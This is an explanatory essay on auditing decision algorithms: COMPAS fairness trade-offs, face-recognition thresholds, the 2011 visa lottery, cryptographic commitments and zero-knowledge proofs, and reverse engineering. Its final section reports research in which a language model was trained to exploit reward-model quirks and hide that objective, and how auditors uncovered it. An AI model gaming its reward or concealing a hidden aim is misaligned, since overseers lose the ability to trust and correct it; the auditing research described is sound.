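For Black defendants in Broward County, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 45 per cent, and for white defendants it gives 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523, or 23 per cent. If COMPAS had had a precision of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent for both groups, the false positive rates would still have been 46 per cent for Black defendants and 28 per cent for white ones, so most of the gap that ProPublica found would have remained.

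When base rates differ between groups, a score that is equally precise for each group cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it makes no false positives. Its designer could equalise one of the two error rates, but the other would then differ. With equal precision and equal false positive rates, COMPAS would have had to flag a share of white reoffenders 1.63 times as large as the share of Black reoffenders it flagged.

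Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities. (Sendhil Mullainathan was also a co-author of the 2004 CV study.) They set out three conditions:

- Among people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, seven in ten reoffend. Without this condition, called calibration, a judge would have reason to treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently.
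- People who do not reoffend receive the same average score in both groups. Otherwise, one group's members get higher scores though they have done nothing to warrant them.
- People who do reoffend also receive the same average score in both groups.

No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The proof also applies to a human judge who estimates risks, and a version of it holds when the conditions are only approximately met.

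Precision, the likelihood that a defendant with a high score will reoffend, matters to a judge, while a defendant who will not reoffend is concerned with the false positive rate, his likelihood of getting a high score anyway. ProPublica drew this contrast in its reply to Northpointe. It accepted that the test might look satisfactory to the company's customers, mainly judges, but asked how it looked to the people the test had wrongly classified.

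Which of the two matters more depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. If a high score meant 30 extra days in jail, Chouldechova's analysis implies that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about six more days on average than white defendants who would not reoffend (30 days multiplied by the 21-point gap in false positive rates). If a high score instead brought treatment or help finding work, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

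The impossibility result leaves COMPAS open to criticism, because a more accurate score might have made fewer mistakes about both groups. Critics thought ProPublica's cut-off between low and higher scores was too low, but Chouldechova found that the error rates also differed substantially at a stricter one.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data included too many people who had reoffended, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But if those rates stay the same, the lower reoffending rate reduces the score's overall precision from 61 per cent to about 52. This weakens Northpointe's claim that the score was useful more than its claim that the score was fair.

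### When the best possible program is less accurate for one group

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently for groups whose circumstances differ. An employer who sees a gap in accuracy therefore can't conclude from that alone that the program needs repair.

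For example, a program might use only each applicant's test mark, accepting those with high marks and rejecting those with middling ones. Whatever their age, 90 per cent of applicants with high marks are suitable, as are 40 per cent of those with middling marks. If 80 per cent of younger applicants and 20 per cent of older ones have high marks, the program is right about 84 per cent of the younger applicants and 66 per cent of the older ones. It rejects 10 per cent of the suitable younger applicants and 64 per cent of the suitable older ones. No other rule based on the mark alone would be more accurate for either group.

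Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a second comparison to the ordinary one. The auditor reweights the whole pool of applicants to have the same mix of marks as the older group, then compares the program's accuracy on the reweighted pool with its accuracy on older applicants. Here the two accuracy figures would match, because the program is equally accurate for younger and older people with the same mark. When they tried this on American census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial groups in predictions of income, but did not generally explain the gap in predictions of who had public health insurance.

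However, the reweighted comparison can make an avoidable gap in accuracy look unavoidable. A foolish program that rejected high marks and passed middling ones would still be equally accurate for young and old people with the same mark. Even a sensible program may rely on a test that provides little information about older applicants, when the employer could collect better information. In *Gender Shades*, the companies' new versions made far fewer mistakes on the same portraits, so most of the original gap came from the programs rather than from unavoidable difficulty in the faces.

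Records of past decisions are also incomplete, because an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. Pfohl and colleagues examine when results from such a selected group apply to everyone. If managers hired people using only information that the program also has, the best model fitted to the employees would still give correct probabilities for all applicants. Those probabilities might be wrong if managers also noticed signs of ability that the program lacks. Someone with a poor score who was hired after a brilliant interview is probably more able than most people with that score, so the firm's records would make low scorers look better than they are. The auditor can't tell from the records alone whether this has happened, so she has to know or assume how the managers chose.

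### Choosing what counts as the true answer

ProPublica counted arrests because nobody has a complete record of crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. A score could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still exaggerate how often Black defendants offend. ProPublica quotes a Canadian study of another risk score, which raised the possibility that bias in the justice system distorts the measurement of "true" recidivism.

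A health-care score provides better evidence of this problem, because researchers could compare the outcome it predicted with the one that mattered. American health systems use such scores to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, than white patients with the same score. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was, and health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients had less access to care.

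Two patients might each cost $5,000 a year, though one has two chronic illnesses and good access to doctors, while the other has four chronic illnesses and poor access. A program that predicted $5,000 for both would be exactly right about cost but would badly underestimate the second patient's needs. An auditor who checked its predictions against the bills would miss that error.

Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, and then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted cost with predicted illness. The company could fix the score because the researchers had traced the bias to the use of cost as the target. More accurate cost predictions would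 not have helped.

### The settings of the test

Even when everyone agrees on the true answer, the error rate depends on how the auditor sets up the program. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the ACLU's 2018 test of Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was marketing to police. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 arrest photographs and searched it for the face of every member of Congress. The program wrongly matched 28 members with photographs of other people.

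People of colour made up about 20 per cent of Congress and nearly 40 per cent of the false matches. So roughly one in ten members of colour was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 other members. The estimate is rough because there were only 28 false matches, but chance alone would produce a result this uneven less than 2 per cent of the time.

Rekognition reports a match only if its confidence reaches a threshold, which the ACLU had left at the default of 80 per cent. Amazon replied that this setting was wrong for police work. It recommended 99 per cent for public safety, according to an extract from its reply in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). But Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who recommended at least 95 per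 cent for law enforcement. Amazon also reran the test on a larger set of photographs and reported no misidentifications.

The ACLU replied that police officers were likely to use the default threshold. Vecchione and colleagues agree with the general point, arguing that audits are most useful when they test actual conditions instead of ideal ones. They cite research showing that some police departments had searched face databases with composite sketches and photographs of celebrities who resembled the suspect. Such departments may not have read the manual's advice on thresholds carefully.

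Amazon's result could still be correct for a police force that follows its advice. But a higher threshold also makes a program miss more of the people who are in the database, and a count of false matches does not include those misses. The number of false matches also depends on the size of the database. The ACLU's searches involved about 13 million comparisons between pairs of faces, so Rekognition produced roughly one false match for every 480,000 comparisons. That rate would be excellent for checking a traveller against one passport photograph, but the ACLU compared each member of Congress with 25,000 faces, and about one member in 19 was falsely matched.

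### Mistaking the model's accuracy for the system's

A model's answer usually passes through people, rules and other software before it affects someone's life. A hiring program might pass 80 per cent of suitable men and 80 per cent of suitable women, so an audit of the program alone would report equal recall. But if a recruiter then interviews 90 per cent of the suitable men it passed and 60 per cent of the suitable women it passed, the employer interviews 72 per cent of all suitable men and 48 per cent of all suitable women.

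*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) compares this with aviation, where engineers and regulators test an aircraft's parts both separately and together, because a fault can lie in the connection between them. AI auditors seldom test how components work together. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Rismani and others in which 57.3 per cent of the measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3 per cent to the full system. They also searched more than 4,000 documents, up to late 2024, and found 58 on audits that treated the connections between components as central. Nearly two-thirds of those 58 proposed or described a method without applying an existing one.

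Testing the whole process is harder, partly because the auditor needs access to both the company that built the model and the organisation that uses it. For a risk score, she would have to follow cases into court. Vecchione and colleagues cite research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges followed risk scores' recommendations inconsistently, which may bring back racial disparities. The error rates of COMPAS describe only the scores judges received, so a full evaluation would also need to record whom the judges detained.

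## Checking the procedure: whether the announced rule was applied to everyone

An employer might use an accurate scoring program and still waive the pass mark for a director's nephew. To detect this, an auditor has to check whether each decision followed the announced rule. Testing the program's accuracy would not reveal the favour, and neither would comparing selection rates, because one favour among thousands of decisions barely changes an average.

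### Four properties of a regular procedure

Kroll and colleagues break procedural regularity down into four properties that an agency can build into its software:

- The agency used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the whole rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- If the rule needs random numbers, nobody with an interest in the result can control them.

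The second property prevents an abuse that the first does not. A tax authority could write a rule that gives extra weight to people of one sex, in one postcode, born in one month. The rule would apply to every taxpayer, but it might pick out a single person the authority already had in mind. American courts have objected to such rules since the nineteenth century, on the principle that due process requires general rules rather than ones made for individual cases.

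A rule can have all four properties and still discriminate. If an employer decides before applications open to take five points off every woman's score, and does so without exception, an auditor can reproduce each rejection. Procedural regularity still establishes which rule the employer used, so a court can judge that rule rather than a version the employer wrote afterwards.

### The visa lottery that did not shuffle

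Kroll and colleagues apply their ideas to the Diversity Visa Lottery, in which the US State Department offers about 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. By law, the department must issue the visas in random order. In *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit described the three steps of the draw. A computer numbers the entries for each region of the world, roughly in the order they arrive. A second program shuffles each region's list. The department then takes entries from the top of each list. It takes 100,000 in all, more than the number of visas, because some winners fail later checks or drop out.

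For the 2012 lottery, the department received almost 15 million entries over 30 days and posted the results on 1 May 2011. Entrants soon complained that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days. Ninety-eight per cent of them had, because the program meant to shuffle the entries took them in the order in which the computer had stored them. The other 2 per cent applied later but were selected because the database had used their entries to fill gaps in its storage.

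The State Department voided the draw within days, explaining in its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) that it was not a "fair, random selection". About 22,000 people had already seen that they had won. Some of them sued to keep their places, and most of these were not selected in the second draw that July. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them because the first draw had been unlawful. It added that reinstating them would be at least as unfair to the winners of the second draw.

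The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) traces the error to a change of software. Managers had dropped a commercial program that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a new one. The contractor tested whether each region's limit and the total number of winners were correct, but not whether the order was random. The managers also did not involve the department's independent verification team.

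The faulty program applied one rule to everybody, and a technician with the stored entries could have reproduced the result. But the rule was "earliest entries win" instead of the one the department had announced, so entrants could improve their chances by applying early. The error came to light only because it left an obvious pattern in the dates. If an official had secretly included ten friends among 100,000 winners, there would have been no such pattern.

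### Why reading the code cannot show that a lottery was honest

A programmer who read the 2011 code might well have found the mistake, but ruling out cheating is harder. A typical lottery program takes random numbers from the computer's operating system, which supplies different ones each time. If an auditor reruns the program on the same entries, she gets different winners, so she can't tell whether the published winners came from the program or from an official's private list. Kroll and colleagues report that the visa lottery's software appeared to work this way.

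An official could also cheat with a flawless program by running it repeatedly until he liked the result. If 100,000 winners are drawn from 15 million entrants with equal chances, each entrant has a 1 in 150 chance of winning. An official with one friend in the draw would need 150 runs on average to get a list that included her, and a thousand runs would give a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one such list. Getting two friends onto the same list would take about 22,500 runs on average. That many draws would be a lot of work with numbered balls in a drum but not with a computer, and the published list would still be a real output of the flawless program.

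Insiders sometimes cheat at lotteries. Kroll and colleagues cite an employee of the American Multi-State Lottery Association who installed software on the computer that made the draw, used information from it to buy winning tickets, and was sentenced to ten years in prison in 2015.

Publishing the entries along with the code would not solve the problem, and many entrants don't want anyone to know they applied. The department could publish a number for each entrant instead of a name, but then its staff could assign a winning number to a friend after the draw.

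### Four tools

Kroll and colleagues propose combining four techniques from computer science. Designers have to build these in from the start, because adding them later cannot fix a badly designed system.

*Software verification* proves mathematically that a program meets its written specification on every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Engineers use it for aircraft software, and researchers have verified the core of an operating system. The proof can't catch a requirement that the specification leaves out. If the contractor in 2011 had specified only the regional limits and the total, a fully verified program could still have chosen the earliest entries.

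A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope. The agency combines a file, such as its program, with a long random key to compute a short string of characters, and publishes the string. The commitment is hiding, because nobody can work out the file from the string. It is also binding, because the agency has no practical way to find a different file and key that give the same string. When the agency later reveals the file and the key, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the published string.

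The random key prevents guessing. If an employer committed to a pass mark between 0 and 100 without a key, an applicant could compute the string for all 101 possible marks and see which one matched.

An agency could still seal a meaningless file, or refuse to open the envelope. A court could then punish the agency and assume the worst about the contents, but nobody would learn what rule the agency had used.

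A *zero-knowledge proof* deals with that difficulty by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. A claimant can prove that she qualifies without disclosing her income. Her software rewrites the rule as a series of additions and multiplications, encodes all the steps in a polynomial and commits to it. The agency then checks the polynomial at a few random points. A false step would change the polynomial at almost every point, so these checks are very likely to expose it.

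The proof concerns whatever income figure the claimant enters, so she could give a valid proof about an invented income. The agency therefore also needs a reason to trust the figure, such as a commitment to it that the tax office has signed.

An agency can use the same technique on its own decisions. It commits to its rule, an applicant's data and the decision, then proves that applying the rule to the data gives that decision. It can also prove that the applicant's score would have been the same if their sex had been different. That would answer, for every real applicant, the question researchers study by swapping names on CVs, but like those studies it would miss the effect of proxies such as career breaks.

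*Verifiable random choice* makes a lottery repeatable. The program calculates all its random numbers from one short random number, called the seed. The same seed always gives the same winners, so whoever chooses it could influence who wins. To prevent this, the agency can commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with a number that outsiders produce later. The agency cannot change its number after seeing the outsiders' number, and the outsiders cannot aim for a particular result because they don't know the agency's number.

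The outsiders' number might come from a public ceremony with dice or numbered balls, from the stream of random numbers that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, or from digits that applicants add to their forms. People could distrust any of these sources. Kroll and colleagues point out that someone could chill certain balls and pick out the cold ones. Even without tampering, the 1969 American draft lottery, which selected men by birthday, favoured some months over others. Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing several sources so that more people will trust the result.

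### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a city wants to hire 100 trainees. Its program scores the applications, takes the highest scorers and picks at random among those tied for the last places. The city keeps the scoring rule secret so applicants can't tailor their forms to it. The table shows what the city could publish and what a rejected applicant could check.

| Stage | What the city publishes | What a rejected applicant can check |
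|---|---|---|
| Before applications open | Commitments to the program and to a secret random number, and the source and time of a future public random number | The city fixed its rule before it knew who would apply |
| When applications close | A commitment to each application, in a fixed order | Her application is on the list, exactly as she sent it |
| At the announced time | The public random number from the outside source | The city could not have known this number when it fixed the list |
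| After the decisions | A commitment to each result, and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applications and random numbers give these results | Her result came from the same program as everyone else's |

The city gives each applicant the keys only to her own application and result. She would probably check the proof with software from a university or a charity, since few people could do it by hand. She can then be confident that nobody altered her form, changed the rule after seeing her name or drew the lots a second time. The city could abandon a draw it disliked and start again, but everyone would see that the promised proof had never appeared.

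The applicant still wouldn't know the scoring rule, why she scored as she did, or whether the rule was fair. If she sued, a judge could order the city to hand over the program. The string published before applications opened would let the judge check whether it was the program the city had committed to using.

She also could not tell whether all the other applications came from real people. The city might have invented applicants and given their places to friends. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that proving a list contains no extra entries is technically difficult, though researchers on electronic voting have developed methods for it.

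The visa lottery would work in much the same way, except that the rule is already public because Congress wrote it into law. The State Department would publish a commitment to its program long before the draw. It would also publish commitments to the entries, and afterwards prove that running the program on those entries produced the announced winners. Some people suspect that the department favours those who have secretly helped the United States, so winners may face reprisals at home. A verifiable draw could also protect them by letting them show that they were chosen by chance.

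These proofs alone would not have prevented the mistake of 2011. The department could have proved that its committed program produced the published winners, even though the program didn't shuffle. Kroll and colleagues therefore also want an oversight body to check that the committed code does what the statute requires. Reading the code helps with this check once the commitment and the proof show that the department ran it.

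An agency can also decline to hold a lottery. *Green card update* (Rahman 2026) reports that the State Department did not open registration for the 2027 draw. A federal court ordered it to do so on 14 October 2026, an appeals court suspended that order on 29 October, and a would-be entrant filed a new lawsuit on 1 November.

### Proving that a secret model treats groups alike

A machine-learning model learns its rule from examples, so its developer may be unable to announce the rule in words. The developer can still commit to the model's parameters and prove that each decision came from them. Scaramuzza and colleagues found in their survey that most research on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning verifies individual outputs this way, and little covers how developers prepare data or train models.

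An applicant may care more about whether the model is fair than about whether the company used the same model for everyone. The obvious way to prove fairness is to run the secret model on test cases and prove that each answer came from it, but this is slow. In *FAIRZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate that one earlier scheme would take 343,000 seconds, about four days, for a small network with 62,000 parameters. The result would also apply only to those test cases.

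Their own system, FairZK, uses no test cases. It proves an upper limit on the gap between two groups' average scores, using the secret parameters and two kinds of summary figures about the population. For each input *i*, δ*ᵢ* is the difference between the groups' averages, and Δ*ᵢ* is the furthest that anyone's value lies from the average of his or her own group. In a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight *wᵢ*, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, the limit is

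gap ≤ ¼ |Σ *wᵢ*δ*ᵢ*| + ½ Σ |*wᵢ*|Δ*ᵢ*.

The ¼ is the steepest slope of the curve that converts totals into scores. The first term accounts for the difference between the groups' averages, and the second accounts for the spread of individuals around those averages.

Suppose a model has one input with a weight of 0.8, the groups' averages differ by 0.1, and nobody is more than 0.5 from their group's average. The limit is 0.02 + 0.20, or 0.22. If the two groups were identical, the limit would still be 0.20. A fair model can therefore receive a weak certificate, because the limit has to cover the worst population that fits the summary figures.

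For deeper networks, FairZK carries the limit forward from one layer to the next. It produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. A cryptographic commitment lets applicants check that later decisions come from the same model. Large language models are much bigger, and Zhang and colleagues cite another system that took about 15 minutes to prove a single output from a model with 13 billion parameters.

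FairZK's guarantee is narrower than it looks because Zhang and colleagues treat the gap between two groups' average scores as the gap in their selection rates. These gaps are equal only if the employer selects each applicant with a probability equal to her score, and most employers would set a pass mark instead. If everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49, the average scores differ by only 0.02, but a pass mark of 0.50 selects all of the first group and none of the second.

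The summary figures also have to describe the people the model will evaluate. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking these figures from census statistics, but the people who apply to a particular employer may differ a good deal from the general population.

### When the company knows the test in advance

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a company could pass a cryptographic audit with a very bad model. Its hypothetical example is an insurer that saves money by refusing valid claims. An auditor will certify the insurer's secret model only if it is accurate enough on a set of test claims. If the insurer knows those claims before it commits to a model, it can choose its training data so that the model does well on them and badly on others.

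In one of their experiments, a model certified as more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit data scored less than 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. In their fairness experiments, the models selected men and women at nearly equal rates in the audit data, but the gap elsewhere was close to the largest possible. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data regularly failed to reveal the manipulation.

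Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, that finding depends on how an auditor would use the scheme. Their designers did not specify when the company sees the test data, but they suggested using public datasets, which a company could study in advance.

Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes is sound. The insurer did commit to a model, run that model on the auditor's claims and report its accuracy correctly. A proof can show these facts about a completed calculation, just as it can show whether a committed program and seed produced a list of visa winners, which is most of what lottery entrants want to know.

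An auditor of the insurer has to infer from a sample how the model will treat next year's claims, and the inference fails if the company built its model around the sample. Social scientists hide audit studies from employers for a similar reason. FairZK, which was not among the nine schemes, avoids this particular trick when it relies on public statistics, because the company then has no test cases to prepare for.

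The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor independently draws fresh cases. The company then proves how the model performed on those cases. Luck and colleagues calculate how many cases the auditor needs. Let *t* be the error rate she will accept and δ a margin. If she draws *n* cases at random and passes any model whose error rate on them is at most *t* + δ, a model whose true error rate exceeds *t* + 2δ will pass with a probability of at most 2e^(−2*n*δ²).

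With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, that probability is below 0.1 per cent. An auditor who wants an error rate of 5 per cent would pass a model that got up to 7 per cent of her cases wrong. She could then be confident that its true error rate was no more than 9 per cent. She would need 40,000 cases to halve the margin.

The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the sample, so the certificate becomes unreliable if the insurer starts receiving a different mix of claims. The auditor also usually reveals her cases to the company during the audit, so she needs new ones for the next. She would only have to know each applicant's group to audit selection rates in hiring, but to audit accuracy she would need thousands of new applicants whose suitability she already knew, and few employers could supply them.

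## Finding out how a system decides: disclosure and reverse engineering

A company can prove that it used the same secret model for everybody without revealing how the model decides. But an applicant who wants to know why she lost points needs an audit that produces an explanation rather than a pass or a fail. The auditor can ask the company to disclose how its system works or try to reverse engineer it.

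### SABRE and the rule of 1984

American Airlines launched its reservation system, SABRE, in 1960. By the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it to book seats on most airlines. Sandvig and colleagues recount that American's employees noticed that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen, even when another suited them better. The employees then looked for ranking criteria that favored American's own flights, such as the airports where passengers changed planes, and called this work "screen science".

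A criterion can favor an airline without naming it. For example, the program might rank journeys by travel time but add an hour for changing planes anywhere except the airport where American routes most of its connections. A rival's journey of four and a half hours with a change elsewhere would then count as five and a half, and appear below an American journey of five hours through that airport.

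Travel agents and competitors noticed the bias, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, and the Department of Justice opened investigations. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the [SABRE] system". In 1984 the Board required the operator of every reservation system to tell anyone who asked which criteria the system used to order flights, how much weight each one had, and what specifications its programmers had followed. In the invented example, a rival could have asked for the criteria and found the extra hour.

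### What reading the code leaves out

The 1984 rule required the disclosure of criteria and weights, which people can read. People may learn much less from a modern platform's source code, and disclosing it can do harm because spammers study published ranking rules to beat them. In 2014 the discussion site Reddit published most of its code but kept one part of its voting system secret for this reason. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale has suggested giving such code only to trusted experts, who would examine it on the public's behalf.

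Sandvig and colleagues like the idea of disclosing code but doubt that it would work, because even experts can't predict what a complicated program will do just by reading it. Teams of engineers write these programs, and none is likely to contain a line that checks an applicant's race and then discriminates. If the program combines many variables, a reader has to plug in values to learn the result. The program may also cause harm only when it runs on particular data. When programmers argued publicly about what Reddit's published ranking code did, some of them began feeding it data and watching the output.

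Machine learning makes the difficulty worse. A learned model's code mostly describes how to multiply and add, and its behavior depends on parameters that no programmer chose. Reading code is still useful for simpler questions, such as whether a lottery program shuffles its entries.

### Building an imitation from outside

In the Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2014), Nicholas Diakopoulos names three obstacles to transparency: trade secrets, the risk of manipulation, and the effort of understanding something complex. He proposes that journalists instead use reverse engineering, which means studying a system's inputs and outputs to work out how the outputs depend on the inputs. His journal article *Algorithmic Accountability* examines five cases in which reporters had used such methods.

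Sometimes a few well-chosen inputs are enough to show how a system decides. Sandvig and colleagues describe how Benjamin Edelman searched Google for health-related words in 2010 and always found Google's own health service in first place. He concluded that Google had apparently written special rules to put its services at the top of some searches, although it had publicly said it never would. After the publicity, Google stopped listing its services first.

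To explain a system's decisions more fully, an auditor chooses inputs, records the system's output for each, fits a simpler model to the results, and measures how often the simpler model agrees with the system on cases she did not use to build it. The choice of inputs matters because she can't try them all. Twenty-five yes-or-no questions alone allow more than 33 million combinations of answers.

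In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how well an AI can audit a model by querying it. They trained eight models on records from a large trial of stroke patients. Four predicted whether a patient would die within six months, and four predicted whether the patient would be dead or dependent on others by then. They then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. In one, they reversed the effect of age on the predicted risk of death. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could send a model any invented patients but received only predictions. It then had to write a formula that imitated the model and list the model's problems.

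Liu and Yang compared the imitations with the originals on the records of patients who had joined the trial later. They used R², which is 1 when the two sets of predictions match perfectly and 0 when the imitation does no better than always giving the average. The AI's formulas had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler formula that an analyst had fitted. But the AI's formulas were harder to read, with a median of 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. Someone who wants an explanation for a doctor or a judge may reasonably prefer a simpler formula, even if it matches the original less closely.

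GPT-6 Astra also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. But the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the experiment doesn't show how often an AI would find a flaw of an unexpected kind. Liu and Yang, who knew what they had planted, also wrote a short program to look for the flaws, and it found all 24.

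An imitation can agree closely with a system and still lack the rule an auditor is looking for. Suppose a hiring program rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than ten years, and 30 of 1,000 applicants have. An imitation without this rule might pass all 30 and match the program on everyone else. It would then agree with the program 97 per cent of the time but be wrong about every person the rule affects. An auditor should therefore check agreement separately for the groups she is worried about, as in a disaggregated evaluation.

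### Removing a trait that the system never sees

An imitation of a lender's program may show that the program uses postcodes and not race. In a segregated city, race could still affect the decision through the postcode. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, developed a way to measure how much a program relies on information about a trait contained in its other inputs.

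The usual test of an input is to scramble it and see how much worse the program performs. Scrambling race would change nothing here, because the program never reads it. Scrambling the postcodes as well would also destroy anything else they reveal about the loan. Adler and colleagues instead change the other inputs just enough that nobody could use them to predict the trait. They run the unaltered program on the altered data, and define the trait's influence as

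accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data.

To alter a numerical input, they rank people within each group and give everyone at the same rank the same value, the median of the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, the median is the midpoint between the two values. The next table applies the method to an invented program that passes applicants with at least eight years' experience and is not given their sex.

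| Applicant | Years of experience | Decision | Years after removing sex | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 4 | Reject | 3 | Reject |
| Man 2 | 8 | Pass | 7 | Reject |
| Man 3 | 12 | Pass | 11 | Pass |
| Woman 1 | 2 | Reject | 3 | Reject |
| Woman 2 | 6 | Reject | 7 | Reject |
| Woman 3 | 10 | Pass | 11 | Pass |

The altered figures still separate experienced applicants from inexperienced ones, but no longer separate men from women. With these figures, the program makes the same decision as before 83 per cent of the time. Adler and colleagues call this agreement consistency, and found it more useful than accuracy when they were auditing a poor program. It also suits an auditor who needs to know how a program decides but not whether its decisions are right.

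The researchers tested the method on three types of model that predicted rearrest, using data about 38,624 people released from American prisons in 1994. In all three, the most influential inputs were the number of earlier arrests, age at release and time served, and sex was among the least influential. On census data, race had only a small influence on predictions of who earned more than $50,000.

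The method alters one input at a time, so, as its designers acknowledge, it may miss two inputs that reveal little about sex separately but reveal it together. The score also doesn't show whether the program was right to use the information. In the table, sex has an influence because the men have more experience, and whether that is unfair depends on whether the job requires eight years of experience.

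### A good imitation with the wrong reasons

Adler and colleagues also built artificial data with three inputs, A, B and C, in which B was always twice A and C was always minus A. A simple model trained on these data used only A. When they removed the information in any one of the three inputs, the model's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to between 50 and 53 per cent, because removing the information in B or C also removed the information in A. A rival method for detecting direct use identified only A.

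When they fitted an imitation to this model's answers, the imitation also used A and matched the original perfectly. An imitation that used B would have matched it just as well on every case in the data while giving a false account of how the model decides, and testing it on more cases of the same kind could never have revealed the mistake.

Similar coincidences occur in real records. Suppose a hiring program takes points off for a long commute, and the only applicants with long commutes are those from one poor district, all of whom live far from the office. An imitation that takes points off for the district will make the same decisions about these applicants. The employer might defend the commute rule as relevant to punctuality, while the district rule looks like a proxy for race or class. To tell the rules apart, the auditor has to invent an applicant who lives in the district but near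 the office, or one who lives just as far away in a rich suburb. Being able to invent such cases is the main advantage of querying a system over studying its past decisions.

Sending test applications doesn't always reveal how a program decides. If the program works out the commute from the postcode, no application can separate the two, and the auditor would have to look inside the program to see which calculation it performs. An accurate account of a model may still be a poor guide to the world. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the unaltered stroke models that doctors would not have expected, but only 11 per cent of them held in later patients, compared with 6 per cent of pairs chosen at random. Most of the rest were probably noise that the models had learned.

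An outside auditor depends on the company to answer her queries honestly. The company could recognise a query as hers and return the answer to a different one. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated this with 1,500 small models and found that access to a model's internal calculations was decisive for detecting it. But more queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating the gap between two groups' average scores.

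### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

Researchers who examine the internals of language models often want to know whether training has given a model an aim that its developer did not intend. This is a broader question than which inputs affect an answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether auditors could find such an aim in a 2025 experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

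Developers commonly train language models using a reward model, a second program that scores answers in place of human raters. If the reward model has a quirk, such as giving high scores to answers that recommend a film, a language model can learn to exploit it. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit dozens of supposed quirks and to conceal this. A user might notice unnecessary decimal places in one answer and a film recommendation in another. Auditors had to find the single aim that explained these habits.

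*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried to uncover a model's objective without knowing it beforehand, and three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that success depended on access. A team with the model's parameters and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only send it queries did not. The training data helped because they included documents describing the model's quirks. Auditors could also study the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of "features", each tending to respond to a particular kind of text.

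Some methods needed only unusual prompts. The model revealed something about the quirks in 1.2 per cent of attempts when an auditor had it write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4 per cent when she had it continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. Only one team lacked inside access, and it may have failed for reasons other than that lack.

AI auditors can play the same game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI investigator that found the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. It often settled on an early guess. The success rate rose to 42 per cent when another program pooled the findings of many investigators. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were crucial to success.

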